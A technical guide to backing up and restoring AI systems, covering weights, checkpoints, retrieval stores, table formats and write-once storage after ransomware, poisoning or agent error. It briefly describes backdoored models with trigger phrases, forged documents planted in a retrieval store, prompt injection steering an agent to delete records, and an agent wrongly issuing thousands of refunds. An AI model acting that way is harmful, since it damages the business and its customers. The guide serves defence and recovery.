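# Restoring AI systems from backups after ransomware, data poisoning or agent error

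## What an AI system consists of and the three kinds of damage it must recover from

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps apart from the original so that it can restore the data after a loss. Companies have backed up databases and file servers for decades, usually by copying them every night, storing the copies elsewhere and restoring the newest one when a disk fails. AI systems need backups for the same reason, but they can also be damaged in ways this routine does not cover. A model can keep running and answering fluently long after an attacker has changed what it learned. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds, can ruin a company's records while using only the permissions its owners gave it.

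Anyone restoring such a system needs to know which part was damaged, what caused the damage and when it began. The start date is often the hardest to establish, and the choice of backup depends on it.

### The parts of an AI system

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data among the components that need securing. Recovery needs a finer division because the parts are stored in different places and change at very different speeds. One example is an online shop with an AI agent that answers customers and can refund them.

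The agent's model learned from training data, which here might include years of support conversations. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and the shop keeps these in files that are often very large. A training run can last days or months, so the training software periodically saves a training checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever else the run needs to continue, such as its position in the data. After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint instead of starting again.

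Ordinary software surrounds the model. Engineers usually pack the program that runs the model and the exact libraries it depends on into a container, which they can start on any suitable machine. Configuration files set which version of the model runs and what the agent may access. Prompts are standing instructions in plain language that the software gives the model in every conversation, such as to ask a colleague before refunding more than 200 euros. Editing one line of a prompt can change the agent's behaviour considerably without changing the weights.

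The other parts change while the shop is open. The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents that the model consults when it answers, such as the returns policy, product manuals and delivery times. The agent's memory holds notes kept from one conversation to the next. The production data consists of the live orders and payments. The database that holds it is not an AI component, but the agent can write to it, so the agent's mistakes end up there.

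Damage spreads mainly from data to models. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, explains that a model takes its decision logic from data, so anyone who manipulates the data also manipulates the logic. Bad data also compromises any further model built on the first one. A model's errors can also get back into the data. If the shop trains next year's model on this year's conversations, the agent's own errors become training data. At a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services, advised organisations to map these flows, including feedback loops, before an incident and to list the service accounts and keys that the system uses.

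Such an inventory is tedious to compile and hard to reconstruct later. Megas and colleagues want investigators to have the version of the dataset used to train a model, the training date and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A company that has copies of some weights and some data, but no record linking them, cannot tell whether the weights were trained on that data.

### Recovery points and the two recovery objectives

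Every backup creates a recovery point, which is a saved state of the system at one moment that can later be restored. Organisations plan backups around two limits. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that an organisation accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a service may stay down.

Say the shop copies its order database and retrieval store every night at 02:00, with an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of four. On Tuesday at 17:00 the storage fails. Staff restore the 02:00 copy and lose 15 hours of orders, which is within the RPO. They have until 21:00 to get the shop running. To lose no more than an hour of orders, the owners must copy every hour. To get the shop back sooner, they need faster equipment or a team that has rehearsed the job.

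These figures apply differently to each part of an AI system. Weights do not change between training runs, so restoring a month-old copy of the current weights loses nothing, while a copy of the agent's memory may be out of date within minutes. Setting an RTO also assumes that a usable copy exists. If none does and retraining takes nine days, the system will miss a four-hour target however fast its storage is.

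Both figures also rest on the assumption that people notice a failure when it happens, as they do with a dead disk. For the other kinds of damage, the time to discovery matters as much as those two figures. This is the time between the first compromise and the moment somebody notices it.

### How the three kinds of damage differ

The table sets ransomware, poisoning and agent error beside a plain hardware failure, the case that most backup routines have in view.

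| Cause | What the owner loses | How it comes to light | The last backup before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed disk | Access to the data on it | At once, through errors | Normally good |
| Ransomware | Access to everything the attacker encrypted | At once, usually through a ransom note | Possibly encrypted too, or readable with the intruder's tools inside |
| Data poisoning | Correctness of training data, weights or retrieved documents | Late or never, since the system keeps working | Readable and probably poisoned |
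| Faulty agent | Particular records, or their correctness | When somebody comes across the wrong records | May contain the agent's errors mixed with other people's valid work |

Ransomware is a program that encrypts files so that its operators can demand money for the key. An encrypted weights file is useless in just the way an encrypted spreadsheet is. But the attack does not teach the model anything. Given the key, or a sound copy, the shop has the same model it had before, down to the last bit. (If the attackers also stole the data and threaten to publish it, a backup is no help with that.)

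Poisoning leaves every file readable. The attacker alters or adds data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wishes. One form is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, which researchers have planted in experimental models. The shop's agent could serve thousands of customers properly and misbehave only with the one who types a certain phrase. Poisoning the retrieval store is simpler. Somebody adds a forged returns policy, and the agent quotes it. Megas and colleagues describe the vulnerabilities of AI as harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and as sometimes inherent in the model or its training data. The NSA and its partners warn that data from third parties may also be inaccurate by accident. Accidental errors pose much the same problem for the person choosing a backup.

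A faulty agent can also do damage without an attacker. Suppose it misreads an instruction and refunds three thousand orders. It uses its own valid account and a function its owners gave it, so there is no intruder to evict or malicious program to find, and the refunds look ordinary in the database. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a trade-press account of the workshop report, a technically secure system can still cause the second kind of harm.

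It is unclear how common agent errors are. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a prediction by Craig Porter, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, that internal breaches of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. This figure is a forecast, and it includes employees sharing too much information as well as agent errors. Porter's other point, that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team starts to investigate, is easier to accept. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two further difficulties that participants in the NIST workshop raised. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, and investigators may fail to reproduce what went wrong because AI systems can give different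 outputs under similar conditions.

These categories sometimes overlap. An attacker can plant text in a web page or email that redirects the agent reading it (prompt injection), and the agent may then delete records using its own valid account. Although an attack caused the deletion, the repair is the same as for agent error. For recovery, it therefore makes more sense to sort incidents by the state in which they leave the system than by who is to blame.

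### Why the latest backup that opens may be the wrong one

Administrators have long restored the latest backup that opens. This is reasonable after a hardware failure, because a broken disk makes data unreadable. The check that matters is therefore whether a backup reads correctly, and restoring the newest one that does loses the least work.

After ransomware, the rule is not enough. The attackers may have used stolen administrator accounts to encrypt or delete the backups too, so organisations keep immutable backups, which no account can change or delete until a set date. The attackers may also have been inside the network for weeks before they encrypted anything. A backup from that period opens normally, but restoring it can also restore their access, so careful teams restore first into an isolated recovery environment with separate machines, networks and accounts. The business data in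 the newest readable copy is still usually correct, so that copy is a reasonable place to begin.

After data poisoning, a rule of restoring the newest backup that opens favors the copies most likely to contain the poison, because opening a file doesn't show what a model has learned. Suppose the system is first compromised at time *c*, the compromise is discovered at time *d*, and backups are made at intervals of *b*. Any backup of the affected part made between *c* and *d* may contain the damage, so the newest one that is certainly clean was made before *c*, by up to *b*. Restoring it loses between *d* − *c* and *d* − *c* + *b* of work, and the recovery point objective (RPO) limits only *b*.

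If somebody poisons the shop's retrieval store on 1 March and the staff notice on 10 April, the time to discovery, *d* − *c*, is 40 days. Although the shop makes nightly copies to meet an RPO of 24 hours, it loses 40 to 41 days of changes if it returns the whole store to a clean state. If it deletes copies after 30 days, it has no clean copy left. To be sure of having one, it would have to keep copies for at least *d* − *c* + *b*, here 41 days, but nobody knows *d* − *c* in advance.

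The age of a model backup matters less than when its training data was last clean. If the shop's data was poisoned in March, weights saved on 5 April are suspect if they were trained on that data, while weights from a run that finished in February are free of that poison even if the shop copied the file yesterday. If the shop built its model on an outside supplier's model that was already poisoned, its archive contains no clean version. The NSA and its partners therefore advise buyers to ask the developers of such models for assurances about their training data. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that reveal any later change to it, but a hash computed after the poisoning can't reveal it because it will match the poisoned file.

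Agent errors break the rule in another way. Suppose the wrong refunds went out between 09:00 and 09:20 and someone notices at 17:00. The 02:00 backup is clean, but restoring the whole database from it would erase 15 hours of genuine orders to correct 20 minutes of wrong refunds, and the customers would still have the money.

Restoration should start from a known-good recovery point, a copy for which there is evidence that it predates the damage and works correctly. Both conditions matter because a copy made before the damage may no longer run with current software, and a copy that runs well may have been made after the damage.

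### What NIST's draft asks for

There is little official guidance on finding such a point. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as Internal Report 8596 in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is voluntary and still a preliminary draft. For each of the Framework's outcomes, the Profile's tables list considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Three of the entries on recovery are relevant here.

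The first, RC.RP-01, covers carrying out the recovery plan. Megas and colleagues scale the response to the type of attack, the type of model and the severity of the incident. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from backups, updates software or changes credentials. More complicated cases involve rolling the software back to an older version, and the most complicated may require retraining the model completely. This scale is sensible and roughly matches the kinds of damage above, with ransomware often near the bottom and a poisoned model often at the top, but it doesn't include a way for a team to tell which level of recovery an incident needs.

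RC.RP-03 covers checking backups before use. The general advice is to test backups and previous models regularly for concept drift (a change over time in how a model's inputs relate to the right answers) or other degradation. The column on securing AI adds that a model's data may have caused the incident and may need changing. Only the column on AI for cyber defence mentions testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning.

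The same thing happens in RC.RP-05, which covers checking restored assets before declaring normal service. Defenders who use AI should look for "residual poisoning" and confirm that accuracy and the false alarm rate have returned to expected levels. For everyone else's AI systems, the entry reads, in full, "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." A bank restoring its fraud detector might fall in the first column and the shop restoring its customer agent in the second, though a poisoned backup is equally dangerous to both. The difference has no obvious reason and may just be an accident of an early draft.

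The three entries total roughly three hundred words, excluding references, in a document of nearly a hundred pages. None of them specifies a test for poisoning, a threshold that a restored model should reach or a way to date the first compromise. For RC.RP-03, the draft refers readers to AI 100-2, a 2025 NIST report. In November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a new draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their mitigations. It focuses on agents and is meant to inform later practice guides.

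NIST has been slow to revise the Profile. It planned an initial public draft for 2026 and held a workshop on the preliminary text in January, but no later draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. Workshop participants raised the need for consistent terms and suggested ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

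European law is no more specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, allows high-risk AI systems to achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". It also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

NIST also intends to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. The agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Guidance on repairing the damage from a faulty agent would belong in Part B. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

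## Choosing what to copy and keeping the copies consistent

To restore the shop's agent, staff need every part of it, in versions that work together. Official guidance on what to copy is brief. Megas and colleagues list validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files, and want organisations to test the copies regularly. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and how they depend on each other. It only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

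### What to store, what to rebuild and what belongs to a supplier

The shop's inventory has to include its tokenizer and embedding model, which are easy to overlook. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because a model computes only with numbers. The embedding model converts a passage of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The retrieval store keeps these lists in a search index.

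| Part | How to have it after a loss | What the owner loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Store, with its version and origin | The means to retrain, or to find out what the model learned from |
| Weights the shop trained | Store | The model itself |
| Weights from an outside publisher | Store a copy | The model, if the publisher withdraws it |
| Tokenizer and model configuration | Store with the weights | Any use of the weights |
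| Training checkpoint | Store while a run lasts | Progress since the last one |
| Training and serving code | Store | The means to retrain or run the model |
| Container | Store | A working set of library versions |
| Prompts, settings and permissions | Store | The agent's rules, such as the limit on refunds |
| Documents in the retrieval store | Store | The facts the agent quotes |
| Search index | Rebuild, or store to save time | Hours of service |
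| Embedding model | Store, or rely on a supplier | The use of the existing index |
| Agent memory | Store often | Notes on customers and unfinished tasks |
| Production data | Store often | Orders and payments |
| Test cases and past results | Store | A way to tell whether a restored system works |
| Model behind a supplier's API | Rely on the supplier | The agent's abilities, until a replacement works |

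Rebuilding is possible only if the inputs still exist and there is enough time. Suppose the shop's documents contain two million passages and its embedding model processes 200 a second. Rebuilding the index would take 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours of a four-hour RTO. Restoring a stored copy would probably be quicker.

Model weights are worth storing even when the owner could train the model again. Training involves random choices and many processors that add numbers in varying order, so a second run on the same data and code seldom produces identical weights. The retrained model would be similar but untested. Containers are also hard to reproduce, because the instructions for building one may fetch newer libraries than they did last year. The finished container is therefore worth storing along with its build instructions.

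Data from the public web needs to be copied too. ETSI wants developers to record at least the source of their training data, such as a page's address, and the date and time they obtained it, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. But that record isn't enough for retraining, because the page may have changed or disappeared since.

The table doesn't list the keys for encrypted backups. The shop needs these to restore its data, and a key stored only on the machines under attack is no use.

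### Parts that have to match

Many of these parts work only in their original combination. For example, if the number 5,012 stands for "refund" in the tokenizer that came with the model but "Tuesday" in the one that staff restored, the model receives a different sentence from the one the customer typed. If the two tokenizers have vocabularies of different sizes, the software may fail to start. That is the better outcome, because when the sizes match, the agent starts normally and produces nonsense.

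The model's configuration includes the number and size of its layers. A wrong size usually stops the program at once because the weights don't fit. Other settings, such as how the model keeps track of word positions or how the software separates the customer's words from the agent's, can be wrong without causing an error. The answers get worse, and a team already looking for poisoning may mistake the problem for it.

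A search index depends on its embedding model in much the same way. To answer a question, the software converts the question into an embedding and looks for the nearest embeddings in the index. An embedding from a different model can't be usefully compared with the stored ones. If both models produce embeddings of the same length, the search still returns passages, but they are unrelated to the question.

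Copies of the parts that change during the day must also come from the same moment. Suppose the backup software copies the agent's memory at 02:00 and the order database at 02:20, and the agent refunds a customer at 02:10. After a restore, the database contains the refund but the agent's memory doesn't, so an agent that relies on its memory may pay again. If the software copies the database first, the agent may tell the customer that the refund went through when the database has no record of it. The simplest remedy is to pause the agent briefly while taking a snapshot of both. A shop that can't pause the agent can save the log of changes to each and replay both logs up to the same moment.

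### How a table can be lost while its files survive

Training data and business records often fill tables too large for a single file. Companies store each of these tables as thousands of files in cheap cloud storage, and a table format such as Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg adds metadata that lets software read those files as one table.

A Delta Lake table's metadata is a log of numbered entries, each listing the data files that a change added or removed. Programs reading the table use the log to choose which files to open, as the Delta Lake protocol specification explains. Removed files stay in storage until a clean-up command called vacuum deletes them, by default after seven days.

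Suppose the refunds table starts as one file, A, with 1,000 refunds, and an employee corrects one amount. In the simplest case, the software writes a new file, B, with all 1,000 rows, including the corrected one, and then a log entry that removes A from the table and adds B. Both files are still in storage. Anyone who restores them without the log gets 2,000 rows, with 999 refunds duplicated and the other listed with both the wrong amount and the right one. Deleted rows can come back the same way. If the shop had removed forged conversations from its training table, a restore that read every surviving file could put them back.

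Iceberg data files are somewhat easier to salvage than Delta Lake's. Delta Lake readers have to take some column values from the log, whereas the *Iceberg Table Spec* requires data files to contain every column, partly to guard against damaged metadata. If the metadata is lost, though, old and new versions of a row still get mixed up.

TechTarget's *Data lakehouse ransomware recovery strategies for AI* warns that standard backup tools for cloud storage fail to preserve this metadata, so the owner must rebuild the table by hand. That warning is too broad for Delta Lake, which keeps its log beside the data and whose specification lists copying a static table with ordinary file tools as a design goal. The article also claims that attackers increasingly target catalogues and pipelines, but it cites no incident.

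Live tables can change during a backup. If a tool copies the data files before the log, the log may include a new entry that names a file the tool didn't copy. It is safer to pick a version number first, copy the log up to that version and then copy the data files it lists, with vacuum suspended until the copying is finished.

Iceberg finds its data through a longer chain of references. A catalogue, usually a separate service, holds the address of the table's current metadata file. That file lists the table's snapshots, and each snapshot leads through further lists to the data files. *Disaster Recovery for Apache Iceberg Tables* (Merced, 2025) describes how a company can restore all these files and still be unable to query the table. Merced works for Dremio, which sells software for such tables, but the failures he describes follow from the format.

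The catalogue may have no entry for the table, or it may point to a metadata file newer than the backup. In either case, an administrator can find the latest restored metadata file and register it with a command. Merced warns against registering one table in two catalogues, because conflicting updates can corrupt the table.

The other failure happens because, up to version 3 of the format, the metadata contains the full address of every file, including the storage system. A table restored to a new location therefore still refers to the old one. Another command writes new metadata with corrected addresses and a list of the files to copy. The administrator then copies the files and registers the restored table. Addresses can cause problems even when no files have moved. The documentation of Apache Ozone, a storage system, describes Iceberg tables that S3-compatible software can't open because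 they were created through Ozone's own protocol. Version 4 of the Iceberg format allows relative addresses, but it is still under development and not yet formally adopted.

This problem arises in any restore into an isolated recovery environment, because that environment has its own storage. A rehearsal can also mislead if the test machines can still reach the production storage. The restored metadata then points them to the live files, and the query succeeds even if half the data is missing from the backup.

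### Reading earlier versions of a table

Because old files remain for a while, both formats can show a table as it used to be, a feature called time travel. The software reads a Delta Lake table's log only up to the chosen version, or opens an older snapshot of an Iceberg table. Databricks' *Work with table history* suggests using this to re-create the output of a machine learning model. Time travel is also an easy way to version a dataset. For example, the shop can record that its current model was trained on version 412 of the conversations table.

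The note is useful only while the files behind version 412 exist. Reading an old Delta version requires both its log entries, which the software keeps for 30 days by default, and its data files, which vacuum may delete after seven. Recent releases of Databricks' software refuse to query versions older than the data-file limit, even if vacuum hasn't run. Iceberg snapshots accumulate until somebody expires them. According to Tabular's *Retain and expire snapshots*, that operation by default keeps snapshots from the last five days, and always at least one. If poisoning goes unnoticed for 40 days, as in the shop's case, the default settings leave no clean version to read.

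Databricks advises against using table history as a long-term backup, and Microsoft recommends a full copy of the data for that purpose. Ransomware is another reason to follow this advice, because the history is in the same storage as the table, and an attacker who encrypts that storage encrypts both.

Copying can also change the dates assigned to a table's versions. The software dates each version by when its log file was last modified, which copying may alter, unless the owner has turned on a feature that writes the time of each change into the log. A request for the restored table as it stood on 28 February could then return the wrong version, so it is safer to select versions by number than by date.

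Restoring a live table to an older version adds new entries to its log, and a job that follows the table treats the restored rows as new data. If the shop has a job that collects training examples from the table, that job may collect the same conversations twice.

### A manifest for each recovery point

A manifest is a small file that names the exact version of every part of one recovery point. (Iceberg uses the same word for its lists of data files.) Backup software should write it when it makes the copies, since people filling it in later will guess. The shop's might look like this:

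```
recovery point:     shop-agent, 28 Feb 2026, 02:00 UTC
weights:            support-model-7, sha256 9f2c...e1a4
tokenizer, config:  sha256 41ab...0c77
training data:      conversations, version 412, full copy
training code:      commit 3be91d0
container:          sha256 77d0...c4f2
prompts, settings:  commit a90f2e7
documents, index:   snapshot 1183
embedding model:    embed-small, sha256 b61e...93d0
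order database:     snapshot, 02:00 UTC
agent memory:       snapshot, 02:00 UTC
evaluation:         refund test v5, 188 of 200 correct
```

A commit identifies one saved state of the code in version control. The sha256 entries are hashes, and a container's hash is called a digest. A digest is better than a label such as "latest" because an engineer can later attach the label to a different container. Showing who vouched for a file also requires a signature.

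Staff can use the last line to check a restore. They rerun the same 200 refund cases, and if the agent gets 150 right instead of about 188, some part probably doesn't match. A normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor, though.

Megas and colleagues want organisations to track and version hyperparameters as carefully as the software itself. They mention prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules (the limits on what a model may do or output) only for AI in cyber defence, but ETSI recommends an audit log of prompt changes for AI systems in general. For Iceberg tables, Merced suggests a backup log with the table's name, the address of its latest metadata file and the time. This log entry would fit into a manifest as one more line.

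Manifests add very little to the storage bill, because thirty nightly manifests can all point to the same copy of the weights if the weights haven't changed. The shop's deletion schedule then has to keep any file listed in a surviving manifest, however old the file is.

### How much space the checkpoints take

Except for training checkpoints, storage is cheap enough that the owner can copy everything in the inventory. Training software commonly stores each weight (an adjustable number in the model, also called a parameter) in 2 bytes, so a finished copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB.

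A checkpoint is seven times as large because resuming the run requires more than the weights. The checkpoint usually includes a more precise master copy of each weight, at 4 bytes, so that very small adjustments aren't lost to rounding. The optimizer, the software that decides how far to move each weight, keeps two running averages of past adjustments, called moments, at 4 bytes each. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB. The position in the data and the state of the random number generator add almost nothing.

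If only the 140 GB of weights survive, the shop can still run the model and can resume training with the optimizer's moments reset to zero. But the resumed run won't exactly match what the original would have done, and it may be unstable at first.

| Schedule | Checkpoints kept | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly for 30 days | 720 | about 706 TB |
| Hourly for 2 days, then daily for 28 | 76 | about 74 TB |

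Backup software often stores only what has changed since the last copy, but this saves little space with checkpoints because training alters almost all of the numbers in them within an hour. Over a connection that carries 1 GB per second, copying a checkpoint of about 1 TB takes a little over 16 minutes, so copies can be made hourly but not every ten minutes.

The thinner schedule saves about nine tenths of the space but makes recovery less precise for any problem that staff discover more than two days late. If damaged data entered the run at 15:00 twelve days ago and the daily checkpoints were saved at midnight, the newest clean checkpoint is from 15 hours before the damage. With hourly checkpoints, it would have been from at most an hour before. Daily checkpoints also let an engineer trace when the model began to behave oddly only to within a day.

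Whether the thinner schedule is worthwhile depends on prices. Suppose storage costs €20 per terabyte per month and the run uses 1,000 processors at €2 an hour each. The thinner schedule then saves about €12,600 a month, but each problem discovered late costs an average of 11.5 more hours of repeated training, or €23,000. Keeping hourly copies for the whole month is therefore worth the money only if late discoveries happen more often than about once every eight weeks. The comparison changes if the lost time delays a product launch, or if nobody notices the problem for more than 30 days, when neither schedule has a clean copy left.

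The owner can also keep a checkpoint from just before each new source of outside data enters the run, regardless of the regular schedule. Ten of these checkpoints take 9.8 TB. If a source turns out to be bad, a team will want these more than any others.

### Models that only a supplier holds

Many companies have no weights to copy because their software uses a supplier's model over the internet, through an API, and the weights stay with the supplier. According to TechTarget, the supplier of a hosted data platform looks after uptime and infrastructure, while the customer has to back up its own data. With a model API, that data includes prompts, uploaded documents, conversation histories and any examples the customer supplied for further training.

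Suppliers retire old model versions, and every recovery point that refers to a retired version can then no longer be restored with its original model. The shop could restore its February prompts perfectly and still have a newer model answering them. Prompts that staff adjusted by trial and error for one model may work less well with the next, and the shop would have to rerun its stored test cases to find out.

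If a supplier offers both a general name for its newest model and a dated name for a fixed version, the shop should use the dated name and record it in the manifest. With the general name, the agent's behaviour can change overnight even though no file at the shop has changed. ETSI recommends that developers help operators cope with model changes, for instance through preview access and versioned APIs, but sets no minimum time for keeping an old version available.

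If the supplier also trained a custom version of its model on the shop's examples, the shop often can't download it. The shop can keep the examples and settings and repeat the training on a successor model, but the result will be a different model that needs testing.

The retirement of an embedding model does more immediate harm, because the shop can no longer convert new questions into embeddings that match its index. This makes the index and every backup of it useless. The shop has to convert all its documents again with another model, which it can do only if it kept the text.

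A company that can't accept this dependence can store a model with downloadable weights and test its prompts on it in advance. This fallback may be weaker than the supplier's model. A model with 140 GB of weights also needs at least two processors with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, and conversations take up more memory. A shop with a four-hour RTO has to arrange for this hardware before the supplier's model becomes unavailable.

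## Keeping backups from being changed or deleted

If an attacker deletes the shop's copies and manifests before encrypting its servers, the shop has to pay the ransom or rebuild. Ransomware groups now try to delete backups first. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on intrusions that Google's incident response business investigated in 2025, calls this practice "recovery denial". The attackers find out where a company stores its backups and how it encrypts them, then delete the backups from cloud storage and local machines. In some cases they have encrypted the local recovery points or disconnected the backup system from the virtual machines it protected.

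### How often attackers reach the backups

Most of the available numbers come from surveys by companies that sell protection against ransomware. The most direct are in *From Risk to Resilience* (2025) by Veeam, which sells backup software. According to its press release (Veeam, 2025), the company surveyed 1,300 organisations, 900 of which had suffered an attack with encryption or data theft in the previous 12 months. Attackers targeted the backup repositories of 89% of victims, and victims had an average of 34% of their repositories modified or deleted. The 34% figure is more useful because "targeted" could include a failed login. Only 32% used immutable repositories.

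Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) has newer figures on how victims recovered. Sophos sells firewalls and other security products, and it commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to question 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries. All worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit within the past year. In 56% of the attacks the criminals managed to encrypt data. Of those victims, 66% used backups to get data back, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. (Some did both.)

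Sophos also found that 55% of organisations recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month. These figures cover all 2,158 organisations, including the 41% that stopped the attack before any encryption, so victims who had to restore everything probably took longer.

Backup sellers report worse results. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 900 managers, found that only 28% of ransomware victims recovered all their data. The average victim got back 72%, while 90% of respondents were confident that they could recover from an incident, according to Compare the Cloud's *Veeam Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* (2026) covers a survey of 700 IT decision-makers for Object First, which sells immutable storage. Of the victims in that survey, 39% recovered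 at least three quarters of their data, down from 57%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Sophos, which counted everyone who recovered any data from backups. But a vendor chose each question. The surveys are decent evidence that attackers target backups and that restores are often incomplete, but poor evidence for any exact percentage. None reports AI systems separately.

### How write-once storage refuses a deletion

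Organisations keep immutable backups in write-once storage. Amazon's S3 storage service offers this through Object Lock, described in AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. S3 keeps files in collections called buckets, and Object Lock works only in buckets that keep every version of a file. Suppose the shop sets its backup bucket to lock each new file for 90 days by default.

1. On 28 February the backup software uploads the weights. S3 gives this version of the file its own identifier and stores a retain-until date with it, 29 May.
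2. On 10 March an intruder uploads an encrypted file under the same name. S3 accepts the file as a new version and leaves the old one as it was.
3. The intruder deletes the file by name. S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, so the file disappears from ordinary listings. The February version is still underneath.
4. The intruder tries to delete the February version by its identifier. S3 answers with error 403, access denied.
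5. After 29 May the same request would succeed.

The second and third steps can confuse the people doing the restore. The bucket may look empty even though nothing in it has been lost, and a script that fetches the weights by name may get the intruder's file. The shop's manifest should therefore list each file's version identifier next to its hash.

Object Lock has two retention modes and a separate legal hold, and they differ mainly in who can get round them.

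| Protection | When it ends | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On a set date | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | On a set date | Nobody, except by deleting the whole AWS account |
| Legal hold | When somebody lifts it | Anyone with permission to manage holds |

Only compliance mode produces an immutable backup in the strict sense. Governance mode mostly prevents accidents. A request to delete a locked file must include a line requesting a bypass of the lock, but AWS's web console adds that line by default, so an intruder using the session of an administrator with the bypass permission only has to click delete. On Storj's *Object Lock*, a similar service from another supplier, the account owner and users with default project access can override governance mode unless somebody restricts them. A buyer who reads only that a product "supports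 Object Lock" can't tell which mode it uses.

Compliance mode also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose an engineer types ten years instead of ten days, and the training run saves hourly checkpoints of 980 GB for a day before anyone notices. At the €20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, those 24 checkpoints cost about €470 a month, or more than €56,000 over the ten years. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first. A bucket policy can also cap the retention period. The cap also helps against intruders, since anyone allowed to set retention periods can lengthen them and run up the bill.

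S3 also has a variant, the event hold, for copies when nobody knows yet how long they must be kept. While the hold is on, the retain-until date stays a fixed duration ahead of the present. Releasing the hold starts the countdown. With a duration of 90 days, an intruder who released every hold would still have to wait 90 days before deleting anything. The drawback is that old copies accumulate unless somebody releases their holds.

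### Snapshots, offline copies and separate accounts

A snapshot records the state of a volume (a virtual disk) at one moment. Storage systems can take a snapshot in seconds and restore it quickly, which makes snapshots the best remedy for many everyday accidents. But an account with the right permission can delete an ordinary snapshot, so ordinary snapshots are not immutable backups as defined here. AWS uses the term differently, calling most of its backups "inherently immutable" because nobody can edit a snapshot after creating it.

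Some storage systems keep snapshots inside the volume they protect, so deleting the volume also deletes all its snapshots. An intruder or an AI agent cleaning up files can do this with one command. Before relying on snapshots, an administrator should delete a test volume and check whether its snapshots remain.

Restoring can destroy snapshots as well. NetApp's *Recover data after a ransomware attack with ONTAP ARP/AI* covers storage software that takes extra snapshots when it detects signs of ransomware. If staff roll a whole volume back to one snapshot, the system deletes all the later ones, which they may need if they went back too far or if investigators ask for them. NetApp's alternative is to copy the volume from the chosen snapshot and leave the original alone. The system keeps its attack snapshots for ten days by default. Once an administrator has classified the alert, however, recent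 versions keep them for only seven more days, or for 24 hours if the administrator called it a false alarm. An administrator who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm could therefore lose the best recovery point a day later.

An offline copy is kept on a tape or disk that staff have disconnected. An attacker with a stolen password cannot reach it, and its safety does not depend on a cloud supplier's software. However, somebody has to connect the tape or disk to make each new copy, and restoring from it is slow. Offline copies therefore suit the shop's weights, which need a new copy only after each training run, much better than they suit the order database or the agent's memory.

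A separately administered account protects backups that must stay online. In a blog post on recovering from ransomware, AWS recommends keeping them under a dedicated recovery account that production administrators can't control. That account controls a vault that is always in compliance mode, and the recovery points are stored in accounts that AWS owns. The customer can also require several named people to approve a restore. AWS is describing its own products, but the same arrangement works with any supplier to keep whoever takes over production from gaining power over the backups.

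These methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. The shop might use hourly snapshots for accidents, nightly locked copies in a separate account for attacks, and an offline disk for the weights.

### Shared administrators, lost keys and stopped backups

Two accounts aren't separate if the same person's login opens both. Many companies manage all their logins in one directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, and attackers who control it can create administrators for everything connected to it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes ransomware groups exploiting misconfigured certificate templates to create administrator accounts that survive password changes. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, advises taking the backup environment out of the corporate directory. Compliance mode limits the damage from a stolen login. Its one exception is that anyone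 who can delete the AWS account can destroy the locked copies in it, so the shop needs to know who has that power.

Encryption keys are another weak point. Companies encrypt backups so that a thief can't read them, but a lock on the encrypted file doesn't protect the key. If the only copy of the key is in the production account and an intruder destroys it, the backup is intact but unreadable. An employee can cause the same problem by retiring an old key that months of backups still depend on. The company should keep the key under the recovery account, with another copy offline. It should also delay key deletions long enough for somebody to notice a mistake or an attack, and regularly test that it can decrypt a backup using only what would remain if production were lost.

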